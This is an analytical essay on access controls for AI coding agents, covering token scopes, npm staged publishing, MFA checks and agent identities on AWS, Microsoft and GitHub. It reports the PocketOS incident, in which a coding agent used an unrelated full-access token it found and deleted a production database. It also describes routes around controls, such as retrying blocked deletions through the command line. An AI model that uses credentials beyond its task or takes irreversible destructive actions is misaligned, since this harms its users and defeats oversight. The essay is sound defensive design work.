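If the token has the default life of 30 days, one authentication covers requests for 360 times as long as the two-hour window in the browser. Many fine-grained token permissions, including those for webhooks and SSH keys, cover actions on the sudo list. A program with the right token can therefore delete a webhook without GitHub asking anyone to re-authenticate.

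A reasonable defence of this is that the developer chose the permissions on a form, and the prompt at creation confirmed who was choosing. But the developer may not have chosen carefully. GitHub lets a tool's maker help by publishing a link that fills in the form with suggested permissions. One of GitHub's examples, for updating code and opening a pull request (a proposal to merge a change), requests access to code, pull requests and workflow files, which define a project's automated jobs. GitHub advises removing workflow access if the token doesn't need it. A coding agent could do most of its ordinary work with such a token, but could not access the webhooks.

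An agent using the token could still do harm within its permissions. GitHub says this example token can push code to a project's main branch, so an agent could overwrite good code unless the project has rules against it. A link can also suggest far too much access or too little, so the user still has to read the form before accepting.

### Deleting a repository from the terminal

GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, requires an extra permission to delete a repository. GitHub's *gh-repo-delete* (2026) explains that the user has to add this scope, `delete_repo`, separately, and *gh auth refresh* describes how the tool opens a browser to do so. An agent with the tool's ordinary login can't delete a repository, even if its user has full control of it.

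The extra scope resembles sudo mode, since a person has to do something in a browser before the dangerous action becomes possible. But the scope doesn't expire, so the tool keeps it until someone removes it. GitHub defines it as permission to delete any repository that the user administers. If a developer adds it on Monday to delete one old experiment, an agent using the same login could delete a different repository on Friday. GitHub provides a command that removes the scope, but the developer has to remember to run it.

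The tool also asks for confirmation, which scripts can skip with an option. According to the January 2026 manual, the tool ignores that option if the command doesn't name a repository, so a script running in the wrong folder won't delete whatever it finds there. The check is useful, but it doesn't stop an agent that explicitly names the wrong repository.

### npm changes course

GitHub also owns npm, the registry through which developers share JavaScript packages. A stolen npm token can do unusual damage because other people's computers download the packages its owner publishes. GitHub's npm rules started close to the position in this section, allowing long-lived tokens that worked on their own, but have since moved a long way from it in stages.

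Until late 2025, many maintainers used npm's classic tokens, which had broad access and could last indefinitely. After attackers compromised several popular packages, GitHub called long-lived tokens a primary route for such attacks in *Strengthening npm security* (2025) and announced that it would revoke the classic ones. It also shortened the life of new granular tokens, npm's equivalent of GitHub's fine-grained tokens. Those that can publish would last seven days by default, down from 30, and at most 90 days, where previously there was no limit.

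On 5 November 2025, GitHub stopped issuing classic npm tokens and began requiring two-factor authentication (2FA) by default for new tokens that can publish. The 2FA requirement would have broken every automated release, so GitHub also added a "Bypass 2FA" option for unattended jobs, which was off unless the maintainer selected it (*npm security update*, 2025).

GitHub revoked the remaining classic npm tokens on 9 December, having planned to do so on 19 November. *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (GitHub, 2025) describes their replacement for people working at a computer. Logging in from the terminal gives a person a session token that expires after two hours, but they still need a second factor to publish during that time. An agent in the same terminal could use the session but couldn't complete a release alone, at least if the second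 factor needs a person. This is stricter than GitHub's own sudo mode, which would not ask again during its window.

The bypass option remained a large exception. The Hacker News' *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) argued that a 90-day token that skips the second factor is extremely similar to the classic token it replaced. It also noted that the attack on the `chalk` package began with a fake email that tricked a maintainer into handing over both the login and a one-time code. The same attack would now give a thief only a two-hour session, but that is long enough to publish a malicious version, which takes minutes.

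GitHub adopted much of this view in 2026. Its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, published on 8 July, announced that bypass tokens would lose their most sensitive powers in two steps. Since the first step took effect on 31 July, bypass tokens can no longer create or delete tokens, change who maintains a package, or manage teams and organisations. A person has to pass a 2FA challenge for each of these actions. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* explains that an attacker with a leaked bypass token could previously take over an account, create new tokens and add another maintainer. The attacker could therefore have kept access after the original 90-day token expired.

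In the second step, planned for January 2027, bypass tokens will no longer be able to publish directly. They will still be able to read private packages and submit a version for a maintainer to approve with 2FA, which is called staged publishing. Since September, maintainers have also been able to choose stage-only tokens, which can submit versions but not publish them directly. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that these tokens can still make other changes, such as marking a version as deprecated or moving the labels that tell npm which version to install. An agent with a stage-only token couldn't release new code, but it could presumably point users to an old version with a known flaw.

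### What the changes cost maintainers

The obvious objection from maintainers is the extra work. A 90-day limit means replacing each token at least four times a year, and the seven-day default means replacing it every week. GitHub acknowledged that frequent replacement "can be challenging for automation workflows" and that the changes might cause temporary friction. In November 2025, users of old versions of Yarn, an alternative to npm's own program, had compatibility problems, and GitHub temporarily restored an older login route for them.

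Staged publishing is even more burdensome, because it requires a person in a process that was automated to avoid needing one. A project that releases nightly would need a maintainer to approve a release every day. GitHub has asked maintainers to report workflows that the January change would block.

GitHub's preferred way to secure npm releases is trusted publishing, which keeps them fully automatic. A maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow file may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of where it is running, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes. This removes the stored secret that could otherwise leak. At its launch in 2025, trusted publishing worked only with GitHub's and GitLab's build services, and GitHub conceded that it didn't yet suit every workflow.

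I think trusted publishing makes the best case for credentials that work without a person. npm has rejected the long-lived secret that skips 2FA but still lets a program publish alone. However, anyone who can change the workflow or the code it releases can affect what npm publishes. A coding agent that can merge changes into the repository may be able to cause a release without holding a publishing credential.

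Even a very short-lived credential isn't safe if the service gives it to the wrong party. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm identified the trusted repository by its name and ignored the permanent number GitHub assigns to it. When a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, someone else could claim the old name and gain the right to publish. Bloom Security, which found the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over ten million downloads between them. Its researchers tested the attack only on their own package and don't know whether anyone else used it.

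GitHub announced a fix on 2 October 2026. A new configuration expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub hasn't said whether this also applies to configurations already used to publish.

Agents make such flaws more serious for everyone else. Based on the dozens of organisations it monitors, Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, usually without review. Version 12 of the npm client is safer in one respect, because it no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user allows them.

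### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used an API token to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, have both published accounts, which agree on the main event.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes an incident with Cursor, a coding tool running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a disk that holds stored data). It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it also had permission to delete volumes. The agent sent one request,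 and nine seconds later the production data was gone.

Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's API treated the request like any other from a script. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company already kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

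Railway knew about this difference before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes permanently and that the 48-hour period applied only to the website.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each one was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or a single environment, such as staging. He concedes that the PocketOS token had access to the whole account, and that Railway's setup process hadn't made the choice clear. Crane seems to have been wrong that no scopes existed, but his complaint is still partly valid. Railway's project and environment tokens limit where a program can act but, as Abdelwahab describes them, don't separate permission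 to add a web address from permission to delete a disk. A token confined to staging would have prevented this deletion, but one confined to the production project would not have.

They also differ over the backups. Crane believed the volume's backups had been deleted with it, and he restored service from a three-month-old copy. His customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway kept separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. The outcome supports Railway on this point. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April message from Crane confirming that Railway had recovered the data. But Crane's alarm was understandable, because he had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery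 was possible.

Crane gives a lot of weight to a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only staging. It is plausible that the agent guessed, but a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its earlier behaviour. The request and the token's permissions are much better evidence, and neither party disputes them.

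Sudo mode on Railway's website would have made no difference here, because the agent never used the website. No one had an elevation window open either. The token's full permissions were always active, and the person who created it didn't know how broad they were. Narrow scope is supposed to prevent this, but in practice it failed when a busy person had to choose it.

Railway responded mainly by making the deletion reversible. Under Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), a volume deleted through the API now stays recoverable for 48 hours, as on the website. This suits unattended programs, because a script can still delete a volume at 3:00 without a prompt, and a person who notices in the morning can undo it. The recovery window works whether the mistake came from a person, a script or an agent. It wouldn't help with a bad npm release, which other people may install within minutes, or with any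 action that sends private data to a stranger.

Railway also recommends that agents connect through its Model Context Protocol server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still change production by mistake if the user includes the production project and one of the server's tools can change it. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection when he claims that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

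### Signing everyone out

Tokens work separately from logins, so ending the logins doesn't end the tokens. For example, *Require SSO sign-in again for your organization*, from the software build and testing service Buildkite, introduces a control for administrators who suspect a break-in. It ends all of the organisation's sessions that began with single sign-on (SSO), where staff log in through the organisation's identity provider. Members who are required to use SSO then have to sign in again.

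Existing API tokens keep working, and so do the tokens for Buildkite's agents, which are programs that run builds, not AI agents. This is the right design for automated work, because an administrator can force hundreds of people to prove their identity in the middle of the day without stopping any builds or deployments.

Buildkite's exception leaves a gap for companies that use AI agents, because it includes the OAuth tokens behind its command-line tool and the Model Context Protocol server that AI systems connect through. An administrator who pressed the button to stop a misbehaving agent would sign out every SSO user but leave the agent connected. Buildkite tells administrators to revoke compromised tokens separately. For an agent, that means revoking both the access token and the refresh token, because the agent could otherwise use the refresh token to get a new access token.

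## The case for a fresh human check on each dangerous action

Revoking an agent's tokens helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. Some designers would rather make the agent wait for a person to authenticate separately for each dangerous action, using something the agent can't operate, such as a security key that needs a touch.

Requiring a fresh check for each dangerous action and requiring a human to complete it work well only together. An agent that can generate its user's one-time codes can supply one for every action, and an agent inside a two-hour window doesn't need to supply anything. With both requirements in place, the agent in the earlier timeline would ask to delete the webhooks at 10:20, and the request would wait until the developer came back from the meeting.

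### Staged publishing on npm

npm has built one of the most complete versions of this idea. Gooding (2026), in *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens*, traces it to the Shai-Hulud attacks of 2025, which combined stolen credentials with automated builds to compromise packages on a large scale. Trusted publishing removed the stored secret from those builds, but at the time npm couldn't demand a second factor at the moment of release. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped short of recommending trusted publishing for critical ones.

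GitHub made staged publishing generally available on 22 May 2026. The consultancy Private DevOps describes how a release now works:

1. An automated build runs `npm stage publish` instead of `npm publish`. It can sign in with the same token or trusted publishing credential as before.
2. npm puts the new version in a queue instead of releasing it.
3. A maintainer lists the waiting versions and inspects them.
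4. The maintainer approves or rejects a version, on npm's website or in a terminal, and has to pass a two-factor challenge. npm refuses access tokens and trusted publishing credentials at this step.
5. npm releases the version if the maintainer approved it.

An agent, or a thief who steals the build's credential, can add versions to the queue but can't release them. If a maintainer approves version 2.4.0 at 10:00 and an agent stages version 2.4.1 at 10:20, the new version needs its own approval.

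Private DevOps claims that only a person who is present can finish the release. That claim is fair for a hardware key that needs a touch, but not for a one-time code that the agent can generate itself.

At first, each package needed its own approval, so a project that released 12 packages together faced 12 challenges. Until the maintainer finished, some packages were public before others they depended on, which could break installations. On 30 November 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers release a group of packages with one challenge, according to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements. The approval covers only the exact packages and versions on the maintainer's screen. A version that an agent stages a minute later has to wait, whereas a two-hour window would let it through.

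Microsoft has added a similar step to NuGet, its package registry for .NET developers. *Introducing staged publishing on NuGet.org* (Douglas, 2026) describes how developers can stage and check packages privately before approving their release.

### Why the direct route has to close

Staged publishing protects little if direct publishing still works, because a hijacked build could run `npm publish` and skip the queue. Maintainers can choose a stage-only setting that makes npm reject direct releases.

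It is less clear how much that setting covers. Private DevOps describes it as a rule for the whole package. But GitHub attaches the stage-only option it added in September to individual tokens, and leaves the powers of existing tokens unchanged. It also describes individual trusted publishing configurations as staging-only. If the setting belongs to each credential, a maintainer who restricts the main workflow but forgets an old token in another project leaves the direct route open. Checking every credential that can write to the package would resolve the doubt.

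Stage-only tokens can still move dist-tags, the labels that determine which version people install. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) introduces a permission that lets a trusted publishing workflow, even a staging-only one, move them too. The permission is off by default, and most projects that rely on human approval should probably leave it off.

Staged publishing is optional. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* notes that GitHub's automatic changes are the moderate ones and that projects have adopted the strongest protections unevenly.

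### GitHub's Proof of Presence

GitHub is testing a stronger check for its website called Proof of Presence, which enterprises can use to extend sudo mode. When someone attempts a protected action, GitHub sends them to the company's identity provider, which asks for whatever proof the company requires. They then return to finish the action. The public preview supports only Microsoft Entra ID.

Companies with Enterprise Managed Users could benefit most, because GitHub normally can't prompt those users but their identity provider can. However, GitHub hasn't clearly said that those users will see the new check.

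GitHub also doesn't specify whether one check covers one action or opens the usual two-hour window. It requires re-authentication "before the action can proceed", which suggests a check each time, but it presents the feature as an extension of sudo mode, which suggests a window. If each action needs its own check, the agent would have to wait for the developer at 10:20. If the check opens a window, GitHub would delete the webhooks just as it does now, although the developer would have given better proof of identity at 10:00. An enterprise in the preview can find out by attempting two protected actions in a row.

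Even a check on every action would depend on the identity provider's settings. If Entra's five-minute grace period applies here, an agent could still act without a new prompt in the five minutes after its user authenticates. A company that accepts a password alone would also get weaker proof that a person was there.

### Other checks tied to one action

Amazon's S3 storage service has offered a similar check for more than a decade. Customers who keep old versions of their files can turn on MFA Delete, which requires a current one-time code in any request to delete a version permanently or change the versioning setting. In the AWS example, Sofía's code produced credentials that worked for hours, but an MFA Delete code authorises only the request that contains it, so an agent has nothing to reuse.

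One MFA Delete code can still permit a lot of damage, because a single request can delete up to 1,000 files. An ordinary deletion needs no code, which is reasonable because S3 only hides the file and the customer can restore it. Only the account's root user can turn on MFA Delete, and AWS discourages using that login.

Developers can get a per-action check in the terminal by keeping their SSH key on a security key. OpenSSH, the most common SSH program, asks for a touch by default whenever it uses such a key, so an agent can start sending code to GitHub, but the transfer stalls until someone touches the device. If the developer has set SSH to reuse open connections, one touch covers every command sent over the same connection, which amounts to a small elevation window.

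TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) describes a safeguard that GitHub announced on 28 July. When GitHub identifies a workflow run in a public repository as potentially malicious, it holds the run until someone with write access approves it in a signed-in web session. The safeguard responds to attacks in which thieves used stolen credentials to add malicious workflow files. Neither a thief nor a coding agent can approve the run with only a token.

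A browser agent might be able to release a workflow run that GitHub has held. TechRepublic mentions a signed-in session but no fresh proof of identity, and an agent in the developer's browser already has that session. GitHub also hasn't disclosed which signals trigger a hold or how often it expects the detection to be wrong, so maintainers can't tell how many bad runs go undetected.

Several companies now sell approval systems for agents. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two, largely from the vendors' own claims. Hypr's AgentPass routes an agent's tools through a gateway that keeps the credentials and gives the agent short-lived tokens for particular tools. It asks a human supervisor to authorise sensitive operations with a passkey. The gateway can protect only the traffic that passes through it. Hypr currently supports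 routing and blocking on macOS, while its Windows 11 version focuses on reporting what agents do.

x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof, also ties the approval to its content. A website that receives an agent's request can ask for evidence that a person consented. The person reviews the action and approves it with a biometric check, and a key in protected hardware signs a record of who they are and the terms they accepted. The website can verify the record itself. If the agent later submits different terms, the signature won't match them.

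| Check | What waits for a person | What one check covers | Could an agent in the user's login pass it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm staged publishing | Releasing a staged version | One version, or one fixed list | Only if it can supply the second factor |
| GitHub Proof of Presence | Protected actions on the website | GitHub doesn't specify | Depends on what the identity provider asks for |
| S3 MFA Delete | Permanent deletion and changes to versioning | One request | Only if it can generate codes |
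| SSH key on a security key | Connecting to a server | One connection | No, if the key needs a touch |
| GitHub's workflow hold | Runs that GitHub finds suspicious | One run | Possibly, in the user's browser |
| Hypr's AgentPass | Operations the company treats as sensitive | One action, according to the vendor | Not without the supervisor's passkey |

### Delay, nights and leave

The obvious drawback is delay. Suppose a project's only maintainer is available from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, and new versions become ready at random times. Each version waits about 15 hours for approval on average, largely because of weekends. Adding a colleague who covers 17:00 to 1:00 on weekdays reduces the average to about ten hours. Covering 9:00 to 17:00 every day of the week instead reduces it to a little over five, so weekend cover helps more than a second weekday shift.

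The wait matters most for urgent security fixes. Whoever writes an urgent fix is usually at the computer and can approve it in seconds, but not if an agent writes it overnight. Private DevOps advises teams to decide beforehand who approves releases on weekdays and during emergencies, and what to do if someone approves a version by mistake. It also warns that release tools may announce a new version as soon as the build finishes, before anyone can install it.

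Developers have resisted much smaller interruptions. Gooding reports that npm introduced two-hour terminal logins and extended them to 12 hours within days because so many people struggled with them.

Asking a reviewer only about risky requests can reduce the burden. Help Net Security's *1Password targets standing privileges with new access management capabilities* (2026) describes a product that approves low-risk requests automatically and sends the others to a reviewer through tools such as Slack or PagerDuty. PagerDuty alerts whoever is on call, which works quite well for requests made at night. But the product grants access for a task, so the agent can still take several actions under one approval. Reviewers who approve requests in Slack should also make sure that the agent isn't signed in to their account.

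Absence is a harder problem when a package has a single maintainer, though a human check handles it better than a timed delay. GitHub now freezes an important npm account for 72 hours after its owner changes the email address or uses a recovery code. A commenter quoted by InfoQ, datakan, objected that maintainers travel and that attackers often strike on Fridays because nobody is watching. If the owner is away for a week, the freeze ends before they return and the attacker can carry on. A staged version isn't published until somebody approves it, so the owner's absence delays the release without helping the attacker.

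The check fails if the thief also gets the second factor. Another commenter, lrvick, described buying the expired email domain of a package's sole author for eight dollars. A password reset sent to that domain could then have given access to code used by about 70,000 companies. Staged publishing would help in that case only if the thief couldn't use the same email address to replace the author's second factor.

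### Automation with no maintainer at hand

Some jobs, such as nightly releases of a test version, have nobody who could reasonably approve them. Trusted publishing can still publish these without human approval, even after npm's planned January change. A sensible compromise would be to publish the nightly versions as a separate package, which few people install, and make the main package stage-only.

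Gooding reports another answer, from Nicholas Zakas, who created the code-checking tool ESLint. He compares npm to a credit card company, which assumes that some cards will be stolen and looks for unusual purchases. Similarly, npm would require extra verification when a release came from an unusual place or departed from the package's normal pattern, and routine automation would run without interruption.

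Checking for unusual locations or times would catch a distant thief more reliably than a misdirected agent. An agent on the maintainer's laptop works from the usual place, and perhaps at the usual time, so its mistaken release could look normal.

### Approving without reading

A touch or a code shows that someone responded, but they may not have understood the request. Private DevOps describes an attacker who controls a developer's computer, waits for a genuine release and tricks the maintainer into approving a version with a backdoor. The malicious code goes out even though the maintainer is present and passes the challenge.

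Security keys make this problem worse because most have no screen. If a developer and an agent both send code at 10:20, the key blinks and the developer touches it without seeing whose transfer that will authorise. npm's list of packages and versions gives the maintainer more information, and x401 signs the terms themselves. Both prevent someone from swapping the request after approval, but a maintainer can still approve a list without reading it. Experiments would need to test whether people keep reading such prompts after seeing many of them.

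Reading the code takes more work than reading the request. In an announcement that Releasebot reproduces, GitHub concedes that human reviewers can't read every line that agents now produce. It suggests using AI reviewers to help. The most thorough setting takes about 12 minutes and finds an estimated 67% of the real problems in a proposed change. A maintainer could use such a review before approving a release, but the review examines the source code, and an attacker who interferes with the build can put something different in the package.

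Anthropic, by contrast, has reduced the number of human approvals. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes agents that review proposed changes on GitHub and approve routine ones under a policy the team writes in plain language. With automatic merging turned on, a change can enter the project without a person handling it. Anthropic says it did this because Claude writes most of the Claude Code team's code and approval had become the bottleneck.

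Anthropic says the team merged more than twice as many changes from June to September, while the share it later reversed fell by over 40%. Nobody has independently checked these figures, and the reversal rate includes only mistakes that someone noticed. The policy sits in a file in the repository, so a team should send any change to that file to a person for review.

A team could combine the two approaches by letting agents approve routine changes and making its npm package stage-only, so that a person decides once per release instead of once per change.

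## The case for giving agents an identity of their own

Staged publishing works because npm lets a program submit a new version but leaves the release to a maintainer. Supporters of separate agent identities want other services to make a similar distinction. If a service could tell an agent's requests from its user's, the password a developer types at 10:00 would raise only the developer's privileges. At 10:20 the agent would still have only the rights chosen for agents.

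AWS marks requests that agents make with their users' credentials, so a policy can treat those requests differently. Microsoft lets a company give an agent its own account. Marking takes little set-up but misses agents that reach the service by another route. A separate account covers every route, provided the agent can't also access its user's login.

### The marks that AWS adds

AWS runs several servers that connect agents to its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The broadest, the AWS MCP Server, became generally available on 6 May (AWS, 2026) and lets an agent call any of more than 15,000 API operations. The agent uses its user's existing credentials and needs the same permissions as the user would. AWS says it chose this design because customers didn't want to build a separate set of permissions for AI.

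AWS's managed servers add two condition keys to each request that they pass on:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any of these servers.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` gives the name of the server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

AWS adds the keys inside its own systems, so a caller can't forge them.

Suppose the storage administrator from the earlier example enters an MFA code at 10:15, and the agent uses the same temporary credentials. The production bucket still has its thirty-minute MFA rule. The company has also added a statement that denies deleting files and buckets under this condition:

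`"Bool": {"aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true"}`

At 10:20 the administrator deletes a file from the command line. Neither Deny applies, because the MFA is 300 seconds old and the request didn't come through an MCP server. The agent then tries to delete another file through the AWS MCP Server.

1. A proxy program on the administrator's computer signs the agent's request with the administrator's credentials.
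2. The MCP server checks the signature and adds the two keys.
3. The server forwards the request to S3 on the administrator's behalf. According to AWS's *Forward access sessions*, such requests carry the user's identity, permissions and session attributes, so the recent MFA presumably goes with them.
4. AWS evaluates the administrator's policies. The thirty-minute rule would let the request through, but the new Deny matches, so AWS refuses it.

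The agent would still be refused five seconds after the administrator entered a code. A shorter window or a stricter MFA condition can't ensure this, because both depend only on how long ago the person authenticated.

The sample rule covers only deletions, so the agent could still overwrite a production file with an empty one. For better protection, a company can limit the MCP server to read-only actions while the user keeps the right to make changes, as AWS suggests to enterprise customers. The company can also apply a rule to its whole organisation, or only to requests from one MCP server.

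The rule also blocks deletions that the administrator wants. If told to delete a named folder, the agent has to hand the job back. The administrator might then paste the agent's command into a terminal, and AWS would treat it as an ordinary human request.

### Requests without a mark

A request without the MCP mark may still have come from an agent. When a coding agent deletes S3 data with AWS's command-line tool, the request goes straight to S3 with the developer's credentials and without the mark. AWS warns that its MCP conditions don't restrict these requests. It recommends narrowing the permissions available through that route and removing terminal access from agents that don't need it.

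This is a large gap because, as AWS observes, coding agents tend to use the command-line tool when asked to build infrastructure. An agent that gets an error from the MCP server might also try the same deletion in the terminal. It could do this without bad intent, since trying another method after an error is ordinary problem-solving.

MCP servers that customers run themselves, including AWS's open-source ones, don't add the keys either. To mark these servers' requests, the customer has to change the code so that the server assumes a role with a session tag, such as `AccessType` set to `AI`, which a policy can then test for. The server sets the tag itself, so the customer has to trust that nobody has altered the code.

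A tagged server uses role credentials, which carry no MFA information, so the thirty-minute rule would block all its requests to the production bucket, including requests to read a file.

The table shows five requests at 10:20, five minutes after the administrator entered the code.

| Request | Thirty-minute MFA rule | Deny on deletions through MCP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator deletes a file from the command line | Lets it through | Doesn't apply | Succeeds |
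| Agent deletes a file through the AWS MCP Server | Lets it through | Applies | Fails |
| Agent deletes a file from the command line | Lets it through | Doesn't apply | **Succeeds** |
| Agent deletes a file through the customer's own server, with the administrator's credentials | Lets it through | Doesn't apply | **Succeeds** |
| Agent deletes a file through the customer's own server, with a tagged role | Refuses it | Doesn't apply, as it doesn't test the tag | Fails |

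### Mistakes in writing the rule

As with the MFA keys, the exact wording of a policy matters. AWS's documents disagree about whether `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is false or missing when a person calls a service directly. AWS's condition key reference supports both readings, while the security post that explains the terminal gap describes the key as missing. A Deny that applies when the key is true works either way, but a statement that allows deletions only when the key is false would refuse everyone if the key is missing from direct calls.

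An example policy in AWS's earlier post on the keys has a more serious problem, because it would block people as well as agents. It is meant to make agents use one particular MCP server for EKS, AWS's service for running containerised applications, so it denies any EKS request in which `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` isn't that server's name. A person's direct request doesn't include this key, and AWS treats a "not equals" test on a missing key as a match, so the policy would deny that request too. AWS fixed this in a later version by applying the denial only to requests that came through an MCP server.

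Customers who blocked agents before AWS introduced the keys also need to check their policies. They could deny actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, but AWS now ignores those actions, so an old Deny on them can remain in a policy without blocking any agent.

### Finding the agent in the log

The marks also help investigators. In the earlier example, CloudTrail recorded Richard's role and his MFA login for an action an agent took. If the agent had used the AWS MCP Server, the entry would also list `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` as the service that made the call.

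However, AWS classifies these calls as data events, which customers have to choose to log. A company that logs only management events, such as server terminations, might therefore see the terminations people make directly but miss those agents make through MCP. AWS promises "a complete record" in its launch post, but customers get one only if they turn on data event logging.

AWS can also tell one connection from another. Since 9 July 2026, agents have been able to connect to the MCP server through AWS's sign-in page. If the user already has a session open, AWS can reuse it, and the user only has to approve the connection. The agent gets a one-hour token and can renew its access for up to 12 hours. Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026) confirmed that the agent's operations ran with the permissions of the user's role, so signing in this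 way doesn't narrow the agent's permissions.

A company can choose which agent programs may connect. If one misbehaves, revoking its refresh token leaves the current access token working for up to an hour. AWS therefore advises administrators who need to stop it immediately to deny requests from that sign-in session, using the `aws:SignInSessionArn` condition key.

### Microsoft's agent accounts

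Microsoft Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own identity in the company's directory. Unlike an ordinary service principal, Microsoft's usual account for software, an agent identity needs a human sponsor, and its log entries show that an AI agent was acting.

Companies can then write login rules for agents. Microsoft Entra checks an agent's identity, risk and context before granting access (Farooque 2026, *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*). A company can block agents that Microsoft rates as high-risk and label agents by type. In Microsoft's example, only agents that the human resources department has approved can reach its systems. AWS's marks can't be used to distinguish agents this way, because they identify the server that passed on a request, not the agent behind it.

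Suppose a company gives its clean-up agent an account that can delete only test servers. A developer passes MFA at 10:00, and at 10:20 the agent mistakes a production server for a test one and tries to delete it. Azure blocks the deletion, regardless of the developer's MFA, because the agent's account has no rights to that server.

This works only if the agent signs in with its own account. If it runs the Azure command-line tool under the developer's login, Entra evaluates the developer, and the company's rules for agents presumably don't apply.

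Microsoft still offered Agent ID through an early-access programme in March 2026 but has since made it generally available. The login rules need a paid plan. According to Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026), they come with Agent 365 and Microsoft 365 E7, and the rollout began in July.

### Apps and workflow tokens on GitHub

GitHub offers apps and workflow tokens as alternatives to personal access tokens. A GitHub App can act for a user or as itself. When it acts as itself, it has the permissions the organisation granted at installation, and GitHub attributes the work to the app. An organisation could therefore let a coding app change code but not webhooks, and sudo mode in a developer's browser wouldn't affect the app.

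Workflow tokens are narrower still. GitHub creates one for each run of an automated job, and it can do only what the workflow file permits. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents as part of these jobs, can now use this token instead of a personal one that a developer has to store. The agents start with read-only access. A separate job checks their changes for threats, and then another job with its own write permission applies them.

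A coding agent on a laptop can still use the developer's login to GitHub's command-line tool, and its requests then look like the developer's.

For companies on its enterprise plan, GitHub also labels agents in the audit log. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* describes an `actor_is_agent` field, which appears beside the name of the user the agent is working for. The field helps an investigator work out who deleted a webhook, but GitHub doesn't present it as something a rule could use to stop the deletion. When the controls became generally available in February 2026, GitHub still planned to extend its coverage of agent sessions to the Copilot command-line tool and the VS Code editor.

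### NIST's proposal

NIST hasn't issued any rules on agent identity yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper, proposes a project to adapt existing systems for managing logins and permissions for agents. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST would build a demonstration in its laboratories with commercially available technology, then publish a practical guide. Following the guide would be voluntary.

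The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk on next steps scheduled for 10 November. That shows wide interest, but not necessarily agreement. NIST has published a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback as it releases material.

| Approach | What it can tell apart | Status in October 2026 |
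|---|---|---|
| AWS condition keys | Requests through AWS's managed MCP servers and all other requests | In force |
| AWS session tags | Requests from a role that the customer's server has tagged and all other requests | In force, but the customer has to change the server's code |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents and people, and different kinds of agent | Generally available, with login rules in paid plans |
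| GitHub Apps and workflow tokens | One app or workflow run and another | In force |
| GitHub's audit log field | Agents and people, but only in the log | Generally available |
| NIST's project | Nothing yet | Draft concept paper |

### Set-up and standing rights

Setting up separate identities takes work that people often skip. AWS finds that developers commonly connect agents with their own administrator credentials, shared development roles or even production roles. A company can create a narrower role for agents, but a developer using an off-the-shelf coding agent still has to select it in a settings file. Microsoft's version requires licences and someone to register each agent.

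The rights also tend to grow. AWS describes an agent that starts with read-only access and gradually gains permission to write and delete in several services, because developers add permissions as they need them and seldom remove old ones.

An agent's own rights don't depend on a person authenticating, so they are always available. In the earlier example, the thirty-minute rule left the production bucket open for about 19% of the working day, whereas an agent role with a permanent right to delete there would have access day and night. Giving an agent a copy of its user's permissions in a separate account is therefore worse for the company than letting it share a login under a thirty-minute rule.

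Supporters of separate identities reply that a company can narrow an agent's rights far more than a person's. On AWS, a program can attach a session policy each time it takes on a role, and it then has only the permissions that appear in both. If the role can read and delete files in ten buckets and the session policy allows only reading, the agent can read those files but not delete them. A security team can also set a permission boundary, which caps what a role can do even if someone later grants it too many permissions.

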